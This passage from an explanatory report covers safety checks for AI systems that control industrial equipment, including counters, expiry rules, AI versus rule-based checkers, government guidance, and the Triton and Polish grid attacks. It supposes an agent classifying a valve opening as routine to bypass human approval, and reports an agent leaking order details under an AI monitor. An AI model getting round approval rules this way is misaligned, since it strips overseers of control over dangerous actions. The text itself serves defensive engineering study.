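These proportions depend on when the researchers chose to pause the line, so they don't predict an accident rate. The timing of the unprotected interval is more informative. It started later and lasted longer on slower networks. On the server with artificial delays, the check missed at least half of the pauses made 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission. Over Wi-Fi, the unprotected interval ran from 20 to 40 milliseconds after submission. Over the long-distance link, it began at 160 milliseconds and lasted at least until 200, the longest delay the team tried.

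With either check inside the controller's cycle, none of the 1,100 commands took effect on a paused line. The authors point out that this follows from the design, so the result only confirms that the software worked. The test in which the operator undid the pauses was more revealing. The interlock let 285 of 1,000 commands through after an interruption, while none got through with the version-conditional command.

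To see how often this would matter in a real factory, the team looked at the event log of a job shop, a factory that makes small batches of different products. If planners made decisions at random times while a machine was idle, fewer than 1% were out of date a minute later, compared with 14% if they made each decision at the moment a machine became idle. After an hour, between 5% and 43% were out of date, depending on how the decisions were timed. One log isn't enough to establish the rate for other plants, but it suggests that a model's one second of thinking is usually less of a problem than the wait for a person to confirm the result. Human approval is often recommended as a safeguard for AI, but here the command gets older while it waits to be approved.

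### Refusing commands that were still good

A counter can also block commands that are perfectly safe. If it goes up whenever anything in the factory changes, a temperature reading from another machine is enough to cancel the restart. For regularly spaced updates, the chance of a false refusal is roughly

λΔ

where λ is the number of updates per second and Δ is the time in seconds between the two readings of the counter. The chance can't exceed 1. On the ARM board, a Raspberry Pi 4, Δ was typically 8.6 milliseconds, so 100 updates a second should cancel about 86% of good commands. The measured figure was 99%. The formula ran low on both boards, for reasons the team hasn't isolated. On the server with artificial delays, the factory-wide counter cancelled 12% of good commands at 20 updates a second and 64% at 100.

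The remedy is to count only changes that matter to the command. When the counter in the PLC covered three fast-changing variables as well as the line's state, 37% to 100% of good commands failed to run, depending on how fast the variables changed. The PLC refused none of 800 commands when the counter covered only the line's state.

Even that isn't enough for a command that depends on a continuous measurement. The team replayed a recording from a hydraulic test rig and submitted commands that required the pressure to stay below a limit. The pressure always did, but the reading changed slightly almost every time, and the counter cancelled 37% of the commands. A counter that advances only when the pressure crosses the limit cancelled none, but it requires the database to re-evaluate its stored conditions whenever a reading changes. With 10,000 conditions, the original version of the database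 could process only about 5 of the 100 updates arriving each second, and an improved version about 11.

The checking program itself needs little computing power. One core of either small board validated 148 to 168 commands a second, taking about 6 milliseconds for each. That is easily fast enough for restarting conveyors, but far too slow for controlling a motor.

A planner's request to stop a machine should skip these checks, because otherwise a database failure could keep the machine running. The system therefore passes supervisory stops without checking their assumptions. It also cancels older commands for the same machine that haven't yet had their last check. Before the team added that cancellation, 238 of 330 restart commands went out after a stop in one test. Emergency stops use separate safety equipment and never pass through the system.

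The authors say that their results do not certify safety. The system enforces only the assumptions that someone has listed. For example, if the planner leaves out the condition that the line must be in run mode, the restart goes ahead after a pause, unless the factory has made that condition compulsory. The prototype also does not verify who is sending commands or updating the database, so a factory would have to add that check before using it. Safety-rated controllers still have to enforce limits on a robot's force and its distance from people.

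### How long an AI's approval lasts

An AI checker adds its own processing time to the planner's. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied how often an approval expires before anyone can use it. They count an approval's age from when the system took the measurements, not from when the model answered.

The researchers used five simulators of self-adjusting computer systems, such as a wireless sensor network and a service that assigns jobs to servers. None of them simulated a factory. The researchers used a fixed program to decide whether each proposed action was acceptable, first at the time of the check and again some steps later. If a system adjusts itself every quarter of a second and the check takes two seconds, the approval is eight steps old when it takes effect.

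After eight steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of correct approvals had become wrong, depending on the simulator. A faster checker wouldn't always help much. In two of the simulators, the verdict on nearly half of all proposals, whether approved or refused, changed after a single step, and waiting longer made little difference. In a third, a simulated online marketplace that repairs itself, the share of verdicts that changed rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so a faster checker would have helped more there.

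The proposed fix gives each approval an expiry time:

lifetime in steps = margin to the limit ÷ recent change per step

Suppose a wireless network may lose at most 10% of its messages. It is now losing 6%, and that figure has recently moved by about 0.5 percentage points per step. The margin is 4 points, so the approval lasts 8 steps. If the answer takes longer than that to arrive, the system discards it and uses a fallback, with no need to call the AI model again.

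With this rule, the share of approvals that expired before use fell to between 0% and 1.8%. A rule can achieve this by refusing nearly everything, so the team also checked performance in the wireless network. The rule matched the score of a system with no expiry (−960, where higher is better), while giving every approval the same fixed lifetime lowered the score to −1,200. The rule's result is good for a very simple formula, but the team compared performance in only one simulator.

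The formula handles gradual change better than sudden change because it averages recent movements and gives the newest a weight of only a tenth. If message loss in the example jumps from 6% to 9%, the margin shrinks to 1 point, but the average movement rises only from 0.5 to 0.75. The formula still allows the approval one more step, and another 3-point jump during that step would break the limit. The paper therefore calls the method a heuristic, with no guarantee of safety.

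The operator's pause on the conveyor is the extreme case of a sudden change, because the line is in run mode until somebody presses the button and there is no shrinking margin to measure beforehand. A factory would probably want both an expiry time for pressures and temperatures that drift and a counter for events such as a pause or an open guard door.

Shraga and colleagues also tested four language models as checkers in the wireless network. Depending on the model, between 11.5% and 36.8% of the approved actions were unacceptable eight steps later. These figures include actions that were already unacceptable when approved, and the test doesn't separate them from actions that became unacceptable afterwards. All four models were small or inexpensive, among them GPT-4o mini and a version of Claude Haiku. A better model should make fewer mistakes when it checks an action, but its correct approvals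 can go out of date just as quickly. The team has tested the expiry rule only on approvals from the fixed program, not yet on approvals from a live language model.

### Rules that an AI helps to write

One way to avoid the delay is to use the language model before the robot starts work. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model read a machine-safety standard and help turn its requirements into a formula. Engineers can verify the formula before installing it, and the system does not use the language model at run time.

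The formula follows the same pattern as the stopping distance of the vehicle near the wall:

*d* ≥ *v*·*T* + *b*

Here *d* is the distance between the person and the robot, *v* is the highest speed at which they can approach each other, *T* is the time the system takes to detect the person and send a stop signal, and *b* is 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. The robot slows down when the person enters an outer zone and stops if they get too close.

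A smaller neural network finds people in the camera images, and fixed code does the rest. Two identical small computers run the whole process independently and monitor each other, so one can continue if the other fails. Across 10,000 cycles in three scenes, the average time from camera to stop signal was 35 to 40 milliseconds, and the longest was 58.

Responding that quickly saves a lot of floor space. Suppose a person and a robot approach each other at 2 metres a second and the robot needs 0.3 metres to brake (illustrative figures). With a delay of 58 milliseconds, the required distance is about 0.12 + 0.3 = 0.42 metres. If the robot had to wait one second for a language model, the distance would be 2.3 metres, and people could hardly work beside it.

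Huang and colleagues also tested what happens when parts fail. The system detected a frozen AI processor in about 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38 milliseconds. It took about 2 seconds to report a faulty sensor, because the designers chose a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A failed computer could take 40 seconds to restart. During that time, safety depends on the other computer, and the design assumes that only one fault occurs at a time.

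These tests measure how fast the system responds, but not how often the neural network fails to detect a person. The authors describe their work as a practical step towards meeting the standard and do not claim certification, although the title calls the architecture "ISO-compliant".

The team also wanted the system to recognise out-of-place objects and dangerous behaviour, such as a worker falling, which simple distance rules miss. But these functions ran only on a host computer separate from the robot's own hardware, and they worked much less well. The team scored them by the chance that the software rates an abnormal example as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. The average score was 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour. On one set of objects the score was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

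### Checking a robot while it moves

The checks on the conveyor end when the belt starts, but a robot's movement may last several seconds, and a person can walk into its path halfway through. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* tests a layer of fixed rules that checks each action before it starts and monitors it while it runs. All the tests used a simulated robot arm on a mobile base.

Across 1,000 trials, the rules stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began. Versions modelled on two existing robot filters, AutoRT and RoboGuard, did equally well at this stage because they used essentially the same rules in the simulation. The full system also caught 61.3% of the violations that developed later, while the other two caught none because they don't monitor actions in progress.

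That second figure is weaker evidence about robots than it appears, because the researchers set the probability that the watcher would notice a violation in each type of environment. Their formula predicted a result of about 60%, and when they varied the setting from its lowest to its highest value, detection rose from 0% to 96.4%. The simulation shows that a check made only at the start misses later changes, however good the check is, but it can't show how well real sensors would notice them.

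The watcher caught only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, mainly because the system looked for people only when it was set up for a space shared with humans. The authors call this a calibration problem. It would matter a great deal in a real factory, where people sometimes walk into areas that are supposed to be empty.

The rule checks before each action took 0.47 microseconds on average, about two million times faster than a language model that takes one second. The average excludes the time for sensing and sending messages, which would take far longer than the checks on real equipment.

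### Is an AI checker worth the delay?

The argument for an AI checker is that it might handle situations that no rule covers. Suppose the line is in run mode, the gripper is open and the counter hasn't changed, but a camera shows a technician leaning over the belt with a torch. The restart command passes every rule, but a model that can interpret the picture might refuse it. A second's delay matters little when the alternative is an injury.

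When people can write the rule down, though, the evidence favours checking actions against it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on software agents that handled shop orders and airline bookings. Many of the rules concern the order of events. For example, the agent must identify a customer before opening that customer's order. The paper's system, Agent-C, translates such rules into logic and checks each action before it runs. If an action breaks a rule, the model has to produce another action.

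Agents built on models that anyone can download followed the rules 37.8% of the time on average without a guardrail. An AI checker called DynaGuard raised this to 73.8%, and Agent-C raised it to 100%. In one case under DynaGuard, an agent revealed the details of an order without first checking who was asking. Agent-C also improved stronger models. GPT-5, for example, went from 83.7% without a guardrail to 100%.

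The agents also remained useful under the formal rules. On the shop tasks, one mid-sized model completed 53% within the rules with Agent-C, compared with under 10% with DynaGuard. These agents worked with records rather than robots, and 100% means only that they obeyed the rules as written. Still, there seems little reason to ask a language model whether the line is in run mode when the PLC can check this in its next cycle.

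An AI checker may also make the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose that 5% of a planner's proposals are wrong, and that a checker normally misses one wrong proposal in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.5% of all proposals are both wrong and approved. Now suppose that half of the planner's mistakes have a cause that also misleads the checker, such as glare on a shared camera. The checker approves all of those, and the total rises to 2.75%, more than five times as many. These figures are invented, but the risk of shared mistakes is a good reason to give the checker its own sensors and a different model. A different model is not enough on its own, because two models that read the same outdated database will both be wrong about whether the line is running.

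So an AI checker's only role should be to refuse actions that the rules allow and that can wait. Any action it lets through still needs a counter or an expiry time.

### A slow supervisor over a fast controller

Many engineers settle on the division of labour that Du and Chan describe, with the language model as a slow supervisor. Their survey also examines how much an error by the supervisor can affect the machine. If the controller responds smoothly to its settings, then

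change in command ≤ *L* × error in setting

where *L* measures how strongly the controller reacts. For example, a heating controller might open a valve by 2 percentage points for each degree that the target temperature rises. If the language model sets the target 5 degrees too high, the valve opens at most 10 points too far. A stable controller can usually cope with that.

This reasoning depends on a limit to the size of the model's errors, which nobody can yet guarantee. A language model may write 800 degrees instead of 80. A simple range check would catch that mistake, but not a plausible wrong value such as 95. Du and Chan allow for large errors being more common than a bell curve would predict, and they call their result a design template rather than a theorem. They say the field's main open problem is the lack of stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop.

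The reasoning also applies better to temperatures and speeds than to the conveyor. A restart command is either right or wrong, so the controller has no small error to correct. The supervising language model may also set the safety limits. If it sets a robot's permitted speed too high for a room with people in it, the fast controller will enforce the unsafe limit. It is safer to let the model tighten such limits but allow only an engineer to loosen them.

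A more basic objection is that AI models now also work inside the fast loop. Vision-language-action models take in camera images and written instructions and directly produce the robot's movements. Du and Chan give the example of Google DeepMind's RT-2, which acts several times faster than the slow supervisors they describe and has essentially no formal guarantees. In their survey, the guarantees get weaker the more directly the model controls the motors. They think the division between slow AI and fast controllers reflects what engineers can prove today, not a permanent limit on what AI can do.

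Safety filters and Simplex switches can still stop such a robot from exceeding a speed limit or entering a forbidden area, much as the safety trips do on the X-62A. Checking what the robot is doing is harder. A planner that proposes "restart the conveyor" gives the checker one command to judge, but a vision-language-action model produces a stream of small movements, none of which shows on its own that the wrong part is going into a machine.

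Some of the methods for the conveyor would still help. The PLC could require a version-conditional command before the model begins each task, and cut off the stream of movements whenever an operator pauses the line. After a pause, the model would need a new permission based on the current state of the station. This would stop the model from continuing an outdated task, but not from doing a permitted task badly, such as pressing a part into place at an angle while staying within every speed and force limit.

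## Industrial plants: the government guidance on AI and Google's cooling controller

Temperatures and levels in a process plant often take minutes or hours to change, whereas a conveyor starts in an instant. The slower pace gives an AI system more time to choose an action and people or other machines more time to check it. On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published joint advice on using AI in such plants, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US agency that helps protect infrastructure from cyberattacks, and its co-authors include the Australian and British cyber security centres.

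### The levels of a plant

The agencies use the Purdue model, a widely accepted way of sorting a plant's computers by how close they are to the physical process. The table summarizes where they say AI fits in.

| Level | What is there | Typical or possible uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small, pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state |
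| 2 | Supervisory computers and operators' screens for one process or line | Detecting early signs of faults and alerting operators |
| 3 | Site-wide production systems and data archives | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work and data analysis |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agent at the pumping station worked at level 2, just above the PLC and two levels closer to the valves than the agencies would expect. But what a model can reach matters more than where it runs, because even a model on the business network can move a valve if its commands have a path to the controller.

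### What the agencies ask for

The firmest advice from CISA and its partners is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). They mean decisions about physical safety, and they advise this because the models can be unreliable and make things up. The advice seems to rule out an AI checker that makes the final decision on whether to open a dangerous valve, as well as an AI controller that opens it.

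The government guidance is less strict about control in general. Under it, operators should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI may be too slow for some processes. The word "limit" leaves room for a plant to let AI adjust some equipment by itself.

The agencies also recommend that operators set thresholds in advance for performance and safety, below which the plant stops using the AI and returns to conventional automation or manual control. They don't suggest numbers, which is reasonable in advice that has to cover both dams and chemical plants. One simple method would be to compare the model's temperature predictions with thermometer readings, and switch the AI off after three consecutive errors of more than 2 degrees.

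The agencies prefer the plant to push data out to the AI, so that the AI never has standing access to the plant's network. This works well for their main example, a model that predicts when a generator will need repairs. It is awkward for a cloud model that controls equipment, because its outputs have to get back into the plant. With a strictly one-way link, a person would have to type them in. Under a less strict arrangement, the plant's own computer would open the connection, fetch one number for each pump and refuse everything else.

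The agencies warn that equipment with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work. They advise buyers to ask whether it can run on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud. They also advise buyers to specify when AI features can be switched off, and to make sure the plant's operator controls the switch. This may be the most useful advice in the document for remote sites, because a fallback that needs the vendor's cloud stops working when the connection fails.

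The document describes every action in it as voluntary and creates no new requirements, though existing legal duties still apply. The agencies also note that current international AI standards are mostly meant for office IT.

### What the 2026 guidance on agents adds

In spring 2026, six of the agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), cited here under the Australian centre that co-wrote it and the December principles. It covers agents in office IT and refers OT readers to those principles, so it doesn't replace them. But it also says that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure, and much of its advice concerns individual actions.

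The guidance repeats that a person should approve high-impact actions in advance, and adds that the system's designers or operators must decide which actions those are. If the pumping station's agent made that decision, it could classify a valve opening as routine and bypass the company's approval rule.

ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn about stale permissions. If a system checks an agent's rights only at start-up, an attacker can later exploit the old "allow" decision. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is done and a central decision point that checks every request. Expiring credentials suit a remote site, but a central decision point doesn't work once the site loses its link.

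An uncertain agent should, by default, stop and ask a person what to do. But stopping can be dangerous in a plant, as it was at Fukushima, and at night there may be nobody to ask.

The document also recommends AI checkers, such as a second agent that can compare new tasks with the organisation's policy before they run. Several agents should agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a person should also approve those with high stakes. A plant that followed both documents could use such checkers for maintenance schedules, but not to decide whether a reactor is safe.

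The strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under this and the December advice, a language-model agent could control very little in a plant. In July, ASD (2026), the Australian centre's parent agency, again recommended starting with lower-risk uses, with minimal permissions and human approval for high-impact actions.

### Google's cooling controller

Google let an AI system control industrial equipment more than seven years before the December guidance. Google (2016) had earlier announced that machine learning from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, reduced the energy used to cool its data centres by 40%. The earlier system only made recommendations, which operators carried out by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found this took too much effort and supervision,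 and asked whether they could get similar savings without the extra work.

The new system ran in the cloud and repeated these steps every five minutes:

1. It took a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded any option in which it had low confidence.
3. It checked the best options against safety limits that the data centre's operators had defined.
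4. It sent its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checked it again, against its own limits, before carrying it out.

If the AI broke a safety limit, the site automatically and gradually switched to a neutral state. Operators could also end AI control at any time, returning the site to its ordinary rules.

The two checks protect against different failures. The check in the cloud stops the AI from choosing a forbidden setting. The local check still works if the cloud's copy of the limits is out of date or something goes wrong with the message on the way. Gamble and Gao list constant communication with the cloud as another safety mechanism, but don't say how long the site waits for a missing answer before it returns to its own rules.

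Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% lower than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% lower after nine months. Google had kept the AI within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings for more safety. The well-known 40% saving came from the earlier system, in which people carried out the AI's recommendations. The 40% and 30% figures may use different baselines, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the safety limits reduced the savings. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the local system rejected an instruction or had to take over. As with the X-62A's safety trips, those numbers would be better evidence of the AI's reliability than the savings are.

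*AI cooling optimization* (Uptime Institute, 2026) reports that Google's 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark. It cautions that such savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other sites would save.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a fairer comparison at two commercial sites: a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI and the existing rule-based controller ran on alternate days so that both faced similar weather. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

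Their paper also explains how such an AI can check its own choices. Every five minutes it considered 100,000 combinations of settings and kept only those that satisfied

μ + *k*σ ≤ *u*

for every limit on temperatures and other readings. Here μ is the predicted reading, σ is how much several separately trained neural networks disagree about it, *u* is the limit, and *k* sets how cautious the system is. From the remaining options it usually chose one with low predicted energy use, but occasionally it tried one it was less sure about, to learn from the result. The building's own control system could then modify the settings before passing them to the equipment.

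The filter works only if the predictions are good. Luo and colleagues write that they could not guarantee that future readings would stay within limits, and that small violations were acceptable in these buildings. Some chemical reactors can't be even a degree too warm for ten minutes, so a plant needs other layers of protection that don't use the AI's predictions.

### AI in direct control of chemical and gas plants

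AI now also controls parts of some chemical and gas plants. The best-documented examples use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to maximise a score. (Google's data-centre controller may not belong to this group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to count it without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar.)

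ENEOS Materials, for example, uses AI to control a distillation tower in Japan that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Conventional automation had not controlled the tower well enough, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level stable and use as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, describes how the company handed over this job. Engineers first trained the model on a simulator built from plant data. For six months, operators then reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The AI began moving the valves itself only after this period, within fixed limits and with the plant's existing alarms and interlocks still active.

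In early 2022 the AI ran the tower for 35 days without a manual takeover or a substandard batch. Yokogawa (2023) reports that over about a year the tower used 40% less steam under AI control than under manual control. Control Global reports that the AI has now run for over four years without problems related to the model. This is a long record for AI in a chemical plant, but the evidence comes from the companies involved and covers only one tower, which they chose because it had room for improvement.

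Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several AI agents using the same algorithm were directly controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents are not language models. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity, but the detailed evaluation was still under way. Here too, the supplier trained the agents on a simulator and connected them to the existing control system to keep its safety functions.

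### Can a person be in the loop and still be in time?

The December guidance calls for a human in the loop, but it also warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. If so, a person approving each action may see nothing wrong at the time, and requiring human approval for the correction may delay it.

Checking every decision would also take a lot of work. A controller with a five-minute cycle makes 288 decisions a day, and each decision in Luo and colleagues' system covered 12 settings. Few people could examine that many properly, and an operator asked to approve one every five minutes would soon approve them without checking. Google's operators had already complained about the effort.

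CISA and its partners suggest a partial solution. Where AI is changing the control logic, a plant can use safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state as points at which a person has to intervene. The operator then deals with a few unusual events instead of every adjustment. This works only if the alarm sounds early enough:

alarm point = limit − rate of rise × time the operator needs

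Suppose a vessel must stay below 90°C and an operator needs 10 minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and act. If the temperature can plausibly rise by at most 0.5 degrees a minute, the alarm should sound at 85°C. If it can rise by 4 degrees a minute, the alarm would have to sound at 50°C, which may be below the vessel's normal temperature. For that vessel, a fixed local controller has to act first and notify the operator afterwards.

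Supporters of more autonomy argue that relying on people carries its own risks. An ENEOS manager quoted by Yokogawa points out that the experienced staff who keep plants safe are retiring. The companies also say that ending manual inputs at the tower reduced workload and stress and helped prevent human error. Dan Fuenffinger, an operator at Google, told Gamble and Gao that "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does."

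The agencies reply that operators who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Retirement makes this worse, because a plant that replaces its retiring experts with AI loses the people who could take over from the AI. At ENEOS, operators used to get practice on the real tower every 15 minutes. After four years of automatic control, some newer operators may never have run it by hand for a whole shift. A plant could have operators practise on the simulator used to train the AI, or regularly switch the AI off on quiet days.

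The two sides agree more than they appear to. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS said that the AI "was never the only safety barrier", which is close to the agencies' position. The evidence so far supports letting a narrow, well-tested model make routine adjustments to a slow process, within limits that other equipment enforces. It does little to support giving a language-model agent the same freedom, since nobody has trained such an agent for years on one tower.

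### A new pump setpoint, layer by layer

Suppose a chemical plant cools a process with water from a pump running at 80% of full speed. As at Google, an AI in the cloud can propose a new setpoint every five minutes. At 2 a.m. on a cold night, it looks for a lower pump speed to save electricity. The figures in this example are invented.

The AI must keep the water at or below 30°C. It uses Luo and colleagues' formula with *k* = 2, which adds twice the uncertainty to the predicted temperature. At 45% speed, it predicts 28.5°C with an uncertainty of 1 degree. The total is 30.5°C, which is over the limit, so it discards that option. At 50% speed, it predicts 27.5°C with the same uncertainty. The total is 29.5°C, so it requests 50%.

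| Layer | Limits | Response to the request |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the cloud | speed of 40% to 95%; water predicted to stay at or below 30°C | rejects 45% and asks for 50% |
| Supervisory computer (level 2) | speed of at least 60% tonight; slowing by at most 2 points a minute | changes 50% to 60% and takes ten minutes over it |
| PLC (level 1) | full speed if the water passes 32°C | follows the new speed |
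| Separate safety system | shuts the process down at 40°C | does nothing |

The supervisory computer sets a higher minimum because a crew is cleaning one of the plant's two heat exchangers, and nobody has sent that information to the cloud. The rate cap also limits the damage from a bad answer, because the pump can slow by only 10 points before the next answer is due.

However, if the water thermometer reads too low, the AI, the supervisory computer and the PLC may all be wrong at once. Only the safety system, which has its own thermometer, would then protect the plant, provided no attacker has tampered with it.

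The cloud link drops at 2:03, when the pump is at 74% speed and still slowing. Stopping the pump would remove the cooling, but keeping it at the last setpoint may leave it running too slowly by morning.

The supervisory computer instead makes each setpoint expire ten minutes after the snapshot it was based on. The pump continues down to 60%, reaching it at 2:10, just as the setpoint expires. The plant's ordinary rules then take over and set the pump to 75%, based on the measured temperature. Because more cooling is safer, the computer allows increases of up to 10 percentage points a minute, so the change takes a minute and a half. The operator gets an alarm but doesn't have to approve anything.

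The link returns at 2:40 and delivers the AI's old proposal of 50%. The supervisory computer discards it because it is based on a snapshot more than ten minutes old, and waits for one based on current readings. The plant has used a little more electricity than necessary for half an hour.

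## Attacks on the protective layer: a petrochemical plant and the Polish grid

In the cooling example, the plant's last protection was a separate safety system that nobody had tampered with. In 2017, intruders tampered with such a system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. In December 2025, attackers damaged equipment that Polish grid operators used to supervise at least 30 wind and solar farms. AI controlled no machinery in either case, so any lesson about checks on AI is an inference, but an AI-driven plant would depend on the same kinds of equipment for its checks.

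### How a safety instrumented system works

Most of the time, a safety instrumented system just monitors its own sensors. If the temperature in a reactor passes a limit, the system cuts off the feed or the heat without waiting for the ordinary controller or an operator. E&E News, a US energy news service, compares the system to a home circuit breaker.

A single sensor could fail in two ways. It might miss an emergency, or it might report one that isn't happening and stop the plant for nothing. Engineers therefore often install three channels and let them vote, so that the plant shuts down when at least two of them agree. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing an emergency (an invented figure, like the others in this calculation). The vote goes wrong only if two or three channels miss it together:

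3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is over 30 times better than one sensor, and one faulty channel can no longer stop the plant by itself.

A demand is an occasion when the protective system has to act, and engineers set a target for how rarely it may fail on demand. The target is hard to meet because a system that waits for years can break without anyone noticing. If such a fault develops once in 500 years on average, and engineers test the system every year, the fault stays hidden for about six months. The probability of failure on demand is then 0.002 per year × 0.5 years = 0.001.

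If the plant has one dangerous demand in ten years, the rate of unprotected events is

0.1 per year × 0.001 = 0.0001 per year

or one in 10,000 years.

This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent and nobody attacks the safety system. A fire that overheats the reactor and also burns through the safety system's cables would break the first assumption. If intruders secretly disabled the safety system for two months once in ten years, its probability of failure on demand over that decade would rise to about 0.0177, which would mean one unprotected event in about 570 years. Even that estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the demand comes at random, and intruders who could also cause the demand would wait until the protection was off.

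### How a shutdown exposed Triton

The Saudi plant was Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), the intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017. From there they reached the plant's safety instrumented system, which used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, and installed malware that researchers later named Triton.

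On 2 June the malware accidentally shut down one safety controller, and the refinery stopped. Schneider's engineers tested the controller, took it to their laboratory and attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault. The refinery restarted after a week, and the intruders kept their access for another two months.

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August the safety system stopped the plant again. Idaho National Laboratory says six controllers shut down the whole facility, while E&E News says two emergency systems shut down part of it. According to E&E News, the engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. The program code on each controller's redundant processors had failed a consistency check, and the controllers responded by bringing the plant to a safe state.

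So a precaution against faulty hardware exposed the intrusion. This was partly luck, because the malware had glitches and a better version might have passed the check. But the system also had a good default, which was to fail closed when it could no longer verify its own program. The company lost 10 days of production and about $938,000 in revenue as a result. Nobody reported physical damage.

Investigators think that the shutdown was the attackers' mistake. The security company FireEye, whose subsidiary Mandiant worked on the case, had "moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing a way to cause physical damage, according to Security Affairs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes a 2021 indictment that accuses an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute of taking part and alleges that the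 malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal. E&E News reports that the attackers' final goal is unknown.

If the allegation is right, the two shutdowns were much less dangerous than what the attackers were preparing. If they had succeeded, the plant would have kept running with a failure probability close to 1, while its engineers still believed it was about 0.001. Julian Gutmanis, who, according to E&E News's sources, led the first investigation, said the worst case was a release of toxic gas or an explosion.

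The safety system had its own controllers, but the attackers reached it through the ordinary control system. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* describes the two systems as "in some manner integrated". Separate hardware protects a plant when a controller breaks down, but it gives much less protection against an attacker who can use a connection between the two systems.

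One barrier that held was the controllers' mode setting. According to E&E News, the attackers could change only those controllers that staff had left in a mode that allowed reprogramming. A plant can make this barrier physical by requiring somebody to turn a key at the cabinet before the controller accepts a new program, and by making sure they turn it back afterwards.

### Thirty sites in one morning

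On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck several parts of Poland's energy sector. A month later, CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, published its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which describes the attacks as purely destructive and compares them to arson.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the remote terminal units, which send a substation's readings to the grid operator and carry commands back. They also disabled the servers that connect older equipment to the network and, at some sites, wiped the computers that display the substation's condition. The local grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. Such substations normally have no staff, so there was probably nobody on site to read the instruments.

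The farms went on generating electricity, but the operators could not monitor or control production as intended, according to a CISA alert quoted by CyberScoop. The national transmission company found no effect on the stability of the grid. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access that generation could have been interrupted, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid that day.

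It is less clear whether the farms also kept their local protection. In two cases the attackers disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults, and the relays could not restart. CERT Polska doesn't say whether those sites had a backup, or whether the relays at the other farms kept working. Continued generation is weak evidence that the farms were still protected, because a wind turbine can run normally without a relay until there is a short circuit.

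Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* reports that Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said in January that the attack had been thwarted and the system was never at risk. But in August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed that a heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents had stopped. The attackers halted the plant's controllers and locked the operators out of them, which shut down a steam turbine and the treatment of process water. The operators began restoring the controllers from backups at about 7:30 a.m., roughly half an hour after the disruption started, while the attackers were still in the network. Customers didn't lose heat or electricity.

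The attackers had come from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the local grid company used for remote supervision. The network let devices at different sites contact each other, which its users had not expected. Help Net Security's *Previously unseen entry vector used to breach Polish energy plant* (2026) quotes Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, on "infrastructure that was assumed to be isolated". Like the safety system at Petro Rabigh, the plant's network was independent only in name. CERT Polska found that this arrangement was common in Poland, and now advises plants to treat such networks as untrusted.

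Staff at the smaller plant also repeated the Saudi engineers' misdiagnosis. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so staff assumed a contractor had caused the stoppage by mistake, and they reported it only for information. The emergency team investigated because it knew about the other attacks, and it took over three months to work out what had happened.

### If an AI had been in control

The only AI that appears in either case was on the attackers' side. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of a program that destroyed files at a manufacturing company on the same day. The attackers apparently chose the method in that part for speed, but it was slower than overwriting whole files.

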